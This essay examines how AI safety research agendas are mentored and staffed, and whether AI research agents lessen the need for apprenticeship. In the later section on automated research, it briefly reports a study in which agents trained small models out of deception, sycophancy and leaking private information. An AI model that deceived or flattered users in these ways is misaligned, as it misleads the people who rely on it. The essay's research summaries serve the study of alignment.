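Four small agendas replace each large one, so to break even they need a combined 20% chance of at least one success. Solving 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.2 gives *p* ≈ 5.4% for each small agenda. This is slightly more than a quarter of 20% because a second success adds nothing when one is enough.

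So the choice depends on whether quartering an agenda's staff cuts its chance of success by more than about three quarters. In Kenna and Berche's model, a group of three has less than a quarter of the total strength of a group of twelve, because splitting the larger group removes most of the useful conversations. That favours large agendas, if strength is a good guide to success.

But even an excellent team will fail if its central idea is wrong. Suppose each agenda's idea has a 25% chance of being right. A team of twelve has an 80% chance of making a correct idea work, which gives the 20% above. Teams of three would do as well overall if each had about a 22% chance of making a correct idea work. If that chance is 30%, each small agenda has a 7.5% chance of success, and there is a 61% chance that at least one of the twelve succeeds. Spreading researchers out therefore looks best when we are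 mainly unsure which idea is right and a few good people could test it.

Thin mentorship weakens this argument if small agendas die out before anyone tests their ideas. Suppose each small agenda would have a 7% chance of succeeding if it lasted, but has a 30% chance of losing its lineage first, as in the earlier example of a lone mentor with R = 1.2. If nobody revives the lost agendas, each one's chance of succeeding falls to 4.9%, which is below the break-even point. Better training could therefore make it worthwhile to run many agendas.

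The comparison also assumes that one success is enough. If the field needs any two agendas to succeed, the chance is about 10% with three large ones and about 12% with twelve small ones. Kidd notes that many agendas depend on other people's work going well, so needing two successes may be more realistic, though two randomly chosen successes might not work together.

#### If agendas fail together

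Suppose every agenda relies on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being false. If each agenda's overall chance of success stays the same, a large agenda succeeds 40% of the time when the assumption is true, and a small one 10%. The chance that at least one agenda succeeds is then 39% with three large agendas and 36% with twelve small ones. The break-even point rises from 5.4% to 6.0%. If all the agendas always succeeded or failed together, the chances would be 20% and 5%, and there would be no point in running twelve.

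Correlation can also favour spreading researchers over more agendas. If only the three large agendas share the doubtful assumption and the twelve small ones are independent, the large ones still have a 39% combined chance of success, compared with 46% for the small ones. But twelve ways of training a model with human feedback might be a worse portfolio than three agendas with very different assumptions.

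In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for this kind of overlap among seven alignment techniques, including debate and training on human feedback. They compared the techniques with seven conditions that might make a technique fail, such as developers being unwilling to accept a safe system if it performs worse. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, but also found notable differences.

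This suggests that calculations that assume independence are too optimistic, at least for the techniques they studied. The analysis is theoretical and leaves out safety evaluations and methods for monitoring misaligned systems. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prioritize a technique that fails in different conditions from the others, even if it fails more often. On that view, adding a second mentor to an unusual agenda might be more useful than adding a thirteenth to a popular one.

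### Sharing mentors within a large stream

Programmes can also give fellows access to more mentors without closing any agendas. The largest example at MATS is the "megastream", a coalition of mentors who work on control, scalable oversight, interpretability and several other kinds of experimental research. Applicants submit one application, which all the mentors consider, so each mentor has less work to do in choosing fellows.

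The mentors also supervise projects together. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor, makes the main decisions and is the first person fellows ask for advice. Other researchers can join as co-mentors, and MATS says some are as involved as the primary mentor. Fellows meet their mentors and collaborators every week, and on some projects fellows also meet each other daily.

If a fellow's primary mentor wants to drop an experiment, a co-mentor who knows the project can disagree. The fellow then hears two experienced people explain their reasons and learns where their judgment differs. But a co-mentor who joins only when needed may not know the project well enough to object.

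MATS reports that megastream projects usually lead to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author, and fellows often go on to work at places like Anthropic and Redwood Research. These results are encouraging, but researchers from those employers pitch many of the projects, so fellows might get the same jobs without co-mentoring. A fairer test would be to give some megastream projects one mentor and others two, and then ask fellows from both groups to judge unfamiliar projects.

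The megastream mainly helps agendas that already have many mentors, because someone else has to know enough to share the supervision. Lone mentors on neighbouring theoretical agendas could try a smaller version, such as a joint meeting every two weeks where two mentors comment on the work of each other's fellows. The second mentor would miss some errors a specialist would catch, but each fellow would get a second opinion on their reasoning.

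### Research managers

A research manager at MATS helps fellows plan their work, deal with problems and work out what to ask their mentors, who provide most of the research guidance. In *About my Job*, a former manager describes meeting each fellow for about half an hour a week, with roughly another hour of follow-up per fellow, such as commenting on drafts. The manager, who had spent ten years in technical roles in finance, found that a deep understanding of a fellow's research wasn't always necessary.

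In winter 2023-24, the median fellow reported getting 10% more done because of their research manager. But when Rocket and colleagues asked about productive hours, the median answer was ten extra hours in ten weeks, or about 2.5% of full-time work. Managers may also have helped fellows spend their time on better tasks, or fellows may have been guessing. Nobody compared these fellows with similar ones who had no manager.

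Managers seem to provide support that most fellows wouldn't otherwise get. When Rocket and colleagues asked mentors whether they would have spent the extra time with fellows themselves, 57% said probably not. Fellows may also tell a manager things they would hide from a mentor who is evaluating them. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after a manager passed on fellows' feedback.

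A research manager is particularly useful to a fellow whose mentor is the only senior person on the agenda, because the fellow has nobody else to go to if the relationship is difficult. A manager who handles planning and reports also leaves a lone mentor more time for research judgment. But the manager may be unable to tell a fellow in agent foundations that a proposed definition has already failed. Of the mentors who had a research manager, 40% suggested that more research experience would help.

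Managers could also help preserve a small lineage by saving, with the fellows' consent, the summaries they already write for mentors about fellows' progress and problems. The next mentor would then have a list of abandoned attempts and some of the reasons for abandoning them. Managers would have to ask for those reasons at the time, since people rarely explain a failed idea months later.

### Longer stays

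With longer extensions, experienced fellows are still around when new ones arrive. Someone who finishes a winter programme and stays for a year can overlap with the next three cohorts. On an agenda with one mentor, this person can do what postdocs and older students do in a large group. A large agenda gains less, because it already has such people.

Money is one limit. According to MATS, the winter 2027 stipend is $6,400 a month and rises to $7,680 during an extension. A 12-month extension therefore costs about $92,000 in stipends, compared with about $18,000 for the 12-week main programme. MATS could fund about five new fellows for the same amount, before counting housing and computing. The extension may be better for an agenda that needs a successor, but a programme looking for talented newcomers may prefer the five fellows.

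One track of the new residency offers a two-year research position to people who might otherwise do a PhD or a postdoc. But residents on this track are expected to develop an independent agenda, so some may leave the lineage that trained them. The first residents start in early 2027, with up to 30 a year across all tracks.

### Mixing fellows from different streams

Fellows can also learn from streams other than their own. In winter 2023-24, they gave short talks every week, and ten former fellows graded everyone's research plans halfway through the programme. A reader from another agenda can notice that a plan is vague or that its conclusion doesn't follow without knowing the details of the field. This gives fellows with a lone mentor a second opinion without using that mentor's time.

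But general discussion isn't always popular. MATS also put fellows into groups to discuss questions like how hard alignment will be. Some fellows enjoyed meeting people they wouldn't otherwise have talked to, but the median fellow attended four of the seven sessions, and about half of the fellows wanted fewer. Fellows might find it more useful to comment on each other's results, especially if the sessions are occasional and leave each stream time to follow its own ideas.

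Large streams can also train people for other streams. In winter 2023-24, Neel Nanda accepted 30 people into a remote training phase, where they watched him do research and worked on problems in pairs. Ten continued as his fellows. Nanda reports in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* that in a later cohort, five people who didn't continue found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part. Eight to ten of those who didn't continue also wrote papers with his help.

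This lets one mentor teach general research skills to more people than he could supervise for months at a time. It probably helps small experimental agendas more than small theoretical ones, since a month of interpretability exercises won't prepare someone to judge definitions of trust.

### Training new mentors

For an agenda with one mentor, the most valuable change is probably to train a second. In the branching model with R = 1.2, a lone mentor's lineage eventually ends with probability 0.69. With two mentors whose lineages are independent, the probability that both eventually end is about 0.47.

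A fellow on a long extension could learn to mentor by supervising part of a newcomer's project. The fellow's own mentor would watch some of the meetings and afterwards discuss with the fellow why they gave certain advice. This takes the mentor's time at first, but the fellow may soon be able to supervise alone.

A little evidence suggests that people learn to mentor by doing it. In winter 2023-24, when 16 of the 23 mentors were new to MATS, mentors estimated that the programme had improved their mentoring ability by 18% on average. One said they would now take two or three interns the following summer, when they might otherwise have felt confident taking only one or two. But the mentors were rating themselves, and the fellows they mentored might have seen less improvement.

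Mentoring can also bring in a new colleague. Vanessa Kosoy said that an earlier MATS cohort led to a researcher being hired for her learning-theoretic agenda. That agenda is so small that one hire matters far more there than in interpretability. However, many first-time mentors hoped that fellows would advance the mentors' agendas and were disappointed by how little was possible in ten weeks.

New mentors may struggle to get places for fellows, since 115 people applied to mentor at MATS for summer 2025, up from 87 the previous winter. Of the 12 advisers who rated the winter applicants, six worked on interpretability and only one on agent foundations. MATS paid special attention to specialists' ratings in neglected areas, which helps, but a single specialist's opinion could then decide which lineages get fellows. Reserving a few places for second mentors on small agendas would reduce this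 problem, as long as someone checked that the work was still promising.

### Could university supervisors fill the gaps?

University supervisors could provide criticism from outside the AI safety community and several years of supervision, both of which many fellowships lack. According to Transformer, researchers who study language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability often rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic work. A supervisor who knew the older literature could prevent some of that.

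But universities mostly seem to add mentors to agendas that already have many, as the conference papers suggested. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, says academia has plenty of students interested in AI safety. Demand for advisers has also drawn some academics into interpretability.

Academics also have less computing power than AI companies, and the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary for technical staff at OpenAI. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the latest models. But Transformer reports that access varies within companies, and that some employees say they have little more than academics do.

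These disadvantages matter less in theoretical work, which needs little computing. A mathematics professor could check the proofs of a fellow in agent foundations, and a mentor on the agenda could judge whether the theorems are worth proving. Since Abram Demski looks for people who are good at both philosophy and mathematics, joint supervision might let him take someone who is strong in one and still learning the other. The mentor would first have to explain the agenda to the professor, but after they had supervised a few students together, the professor might be able to judge some of the problems too.

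The main obstacle may be that academics and safety researchers don't know or trust each other. Many academics dismissed alignment until recently, and safety researchers often prefer people they already know. Alex Altair of Dovetail told Transformer that vetting a stranger takes much more work than taking on someone familiar. This preference is understandable in a small team, but it makes successors from outside the existing community harder to find.

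The residency has a track for professors and other experienced researchers who want to move into AI safety, which could help small lineages. These researchers would arrive with research skills and perhaps experience supervising students, so they would mainly need to learn what is specific to an agenda. MATS could pair some of them with lone mentors and ask each pair to supervise a fellow together.

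## Do AI systems that do research reduce the need for apprenticeship?

The answer depends on whether AI systems learn to judge research or only to carry it out. If they only carry it out, each senior researcher will have far more results to judge, and apprenticeship will matter more because it trains people who can judge them. If AI systems also learn to judge research well, newcomers could learn from them, or an agenda could continue without newcomers, and it would matter less whether senior researchers passed their judgment on to other people.

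So far, AI systems have been good at running experiments and at improving a method when a score measures how well it works. They have done much worse on open-ended questions, where a researcher has to decide what would count as an answer.

### Do juniors lose the work they learn from?

MATS Research's interviews in late 2025 mostly support the prediction that apprenticeship will matter more. Senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors, because they noticed when the code was badly designed and told the tool what to fix. Juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. Organizations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with the research taste to direct AI systems. These impressions mostly concern engineering and are about a year old, so the gap between senior and junior engineers may have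 changed.

If employers want fewer juniors, fewer people will get supervised jobs where they can learn to lead research. The juniors who remain may also lose the routine work through which earlier researchers developed their taste. For example, the fellow whose probe seemed to detect truth had built the dataset, so they could tell the mentor how they had made the false statements. If an AI agent had built it, the fellow might have had the same 96% accuracy without knowing how the false statements were made.

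The interviews don't show whether juniors who use AI tools learn more slowly. Juniors know less to begin with, so they would get less out of the tools even if they were learning as fast as ever. The senior engineers presumably learned to program before AI agents existed, so their experience doesn't show how well people who start with agents will learn.

AI agents could also speed up learning. If agents shortened a three-month project to two weeks, a fellow could see the results of about 26 choices of problem a year instead of four. To see which effect is larger, a fellowship could randomly assign half its fellows to write their own code for the first month, then test how well all the fellows spot errors planted in experiments that an agent ran.

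### Which judgments do AI agents get wrong?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike what it has seen before. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

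The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors also thought that the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Several judgments had gone wrong:

- The agents stopped exploring too early. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other gave up on six approaches within 14 hours and never went back, with over 100 hours left.
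- They tested ideas on data that was small, artificial or hand-picked, so a failed test said little about the idea.
- They concluded too much. After a few internal signals failed to detect unusual data, one agent decided that no internal signal would work.
- They couldn't tell which criticisms mattered. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

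These are mostly failures in exploring, designing experiments and judging results, which are parts of research taste. They resemble mistakes a mentor corrects, as Checkhov did when the Glasgow physicists accepted low readings too soon.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. More money probably wouldn't have helped the original agents, since both left over half their model budget unspent. However, two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the submissions. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study.

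There was also no junior researcher for comparison. The authors had worked on their questions for months, and a new fellow with six days and no mentor might have been rejected too. So agents could perform much worse than a research lead and still do much of a fellow's work.

### When a score can stand in for a mentor

Agents did much better on alignment problems with a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and revealing private information. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find a way to train a small model out of it. Each method used about 30 minutes of training. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests, and the agents could read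 each other's results before trying again.

The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. They also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

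The study came out of Anthropic's fellowship, and Chen and colleagues say it isn't a direct comparison of human researchers and agents. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them, while the agents learned from every attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. If 150 equally good methods were scored with normally distributed random error, the top score would on average exceed the methods' true value by about 2.6 standard deviations. The participants also may not have been the strongest alignment researchers.

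In the same study, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both sets did about equally well, so the agents didn't seem to need an experienced person to choose a direction for these problems. But a mentor who responds to results every week does more than supply one written idea. All the agents also began with a survey of the published literature. In one run without it, they closed 21% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 29% in a run with it. On a small agenda with few papers, agents would have less literature to draw on.

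People had also made the most important choices before the agents started, deciding which behaviours mattered and which tests measured them. When agents optimized only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so somebody had to know to use several. In agent foundations, working out what to measure is a large part of the research.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment includes many fuzzy tasks where errors are hard to spot. Automated research on them could look convincing and still contain mistakes that both people and agents miss. If so, AI labour increases the need for people who can recognize such mistakes, and apprenticeship is one of the main ways to train them.

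### Can models learn to predict which ideas will work?

Researchers have started training models directly on research judgment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two ideas for the same goal would score better on a set of benchmarks. The model learned from descriptions of 6,000 pairs of ideas with known results and had a tool for finding earlier papers. They tested it on pairs that included at least one newer idea. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model on a similar task, using 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards.

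| Test | Trained model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wen, 1,585 pairs | 77% | About 52% for GPT-4.1 without the training |
| Wen, 45 pairs in language processing | 64% | 49% for the majority vote of five experts |
| Mule, 869 pairs in language processing | 77% | 61% for GPT-5 |
| Mule, 705 pairs from other fields | 46% | 46% for GPT-5 |

A model got credit for a pair only if it picked the better idea with the ideas shown in either order, so guessing at random each time would score about 25%. The experts chose once per pair, so guessing would score 50%.

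The experts had written 19 papers on average, yet as a group they scored 49%, no better than a coin flip. This is surprising, because fast feedback on untested ideas is one of the main things a mentor is supposed to provide. But the pairs were difficult, and each expert spent about nine minutes on a short description of someone else's idea. A mentor knows much more about a fellow's project, and often helps by improving an experiment rather than predicting a winner. The model's lead over the experts is also uncertain, since it amounts to seven pairs out of 45.

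Even an accurate model might be a poor teacher, because a fellow could learn from it which idea to try without learning why. Wen and colleagues found that training on outcomes alone gave 77% accuracy, while adding written reasoning to the training gave 48%. Mule and colleagues trained models to explain their choices, and one often gave superficial reasons, such as that an idea was more recent, although the descriptions of the ideas contained no dates.

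The data might be more useful to fellows than the model. With thousands of pairs of ideas whose results are known, a newcomer could predict which idea did better and check the answer within minutes, instead of waiting months for their own project to finish. They could do this without a mentor, but only in areas where benchmarks can measure which idea is better.

Choosing between two ideas is also easier than coming up with a good one. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature published through 2025, then compared them with papers from 2026. The proposals' ideas resembled those in the new papers about 18% as closely as the new papers' ideas resembled each other. The proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations much more often than their concrete approaches. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings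 to proposals that resembled none of the papers, although a proposal could be good without resembling any of them.

Models may also share preferences, which matters for a field that runs many agendas as a hedge. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, asked eight models to choose between a next step that a finished project's authors had recommended and a plausible alternative from a similar paper. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models consistently preferred the alternative. Similarly, in Chen's study, 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique. If mentors on different agendas all take advice from the same few models, their agendas could become more likely to fail together.

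### Could one mentor run a whole agenda with AI agents?

One mentor could probably handle a large number of results if a score can sort them. Chen and colleagues collected 1,601 methods, each with a written description. A mentor who spent ten minutes reading each description would need 267 hours, or about 44 weeks at six hours a week, but the scores made most of that reading unnecessary.

Without a reliable score, the mentor's time limits how many results can be judged. If each result takes half an hour to judge, a mentor with six hours a week can judge 12, however many the agents produce. A lone mentor in agent foundations might therefore gain a good assistant for checking proofs and searching the literature, but not the equivalent of a large team.

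AI labour could also make a lineage more likely to end, even while the agenda produces more papers than ever. Many mentors take fellows partly because the fellows advance their projects. An agent in Chen's study cost about $4 an hour, much less than a fellow's stipend, so a busy mentor might take fewer fellows. In the earlier branching model, training six fellows instead of 12 would cut the replacement number from 1.2 to 0.6 and raise the chance of leaving no successor from 30% to 55%.

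However, agents that save mentors time could leave them more time for fellows. Agents may also keep better records than people do. Each agent in Chen's study had to describe its method and the reasons for it before it saw any results, and the description stayed on file even if the method failed. A newcomer who took over an agenda could use these records to look up failed methods, which papers often leave out, but would still have to work out why they failed.

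### Can a model learn judgment that only one person holds?

A model trained on published work can learn only what that work reveals, which includes some taste. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) describes training models on records of which journals accepted a piece of research, and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations. But an unpopular alignment agenda may have few citations even if its mentor has excellent judgment.

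Small agendas also have too little training data. Wen and colleagues trained on 6,000 pairs, while the 27 conference papers on agent foundations would yield only 351 pairs. There is also no benchmark for judging which of two definitions of agency is better. A model trained on another field might not help much, since Mule's model fell from 77% to 46% outside language processing. And if a mentor tried and dropped a definition without writing about it, training on papers won't recover the reason.

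An AI model may be able to learn a mentor's judgment directly from the mentor's ratings of research ideas. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked two PhD researchers to rate 2,000 research ideas each, then trained a separate model on each person's ratings. On new ideas, the models predicted which of two ideas their own researcher preferred in 77% and 80% of pairs. An agenda's only mentor could rate ideas in the same way before leaving. At a minute per idea, 2,000 ratings would take about 33 hours, compared with 24 hours to mentor one fellow for 12 weeks at two hours a week. Unlike a recorded talk, the model could then give newcomers feedback on their own ideas.

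But the model trained on the other researcher's ratings did nearly as well, at about 75% in both cases. So the models mostly learned taste that the two people shared. The ideas came from subjects as different as mathematics and public policy, so the ratings probably captured little specialized judgment. Gu and colleagues also measured what people liked, not which ideas succeeded. A copy of a mentor's preferences would include the mentor's blind spots and couldn't adapt when researchers learned something new.

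A better test for alignment would use ideas from a single small agenda. The agenda's mentor could rate several hundred of them, and researchers could check whether a model trained on those ratings predicted the mentor's later ratings better than a model trained on ratings by someone from a neighbouring agenda. If it did, a model could preserve some of the judgment specific to that agenda after the mentor left. If the two models did equally well, the other rater might already share most of the mentor's judgment, or the ratings might not have captured what made the mentor's judgment different.

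How long a lineage needs to last also depends on how fast models improve. In *TasteVal* (2026), models predicted the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments before seeing the results. They had closed half the gap between a simple guess based on the last score and the best possible prediction. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by about October 2030. A fellow who starts now and takes six years to become a mentor would finish in 2032. But predicting a score is a much narrower skill than choosing a research problem, and progress in one may be weak evidence of progress in the other.
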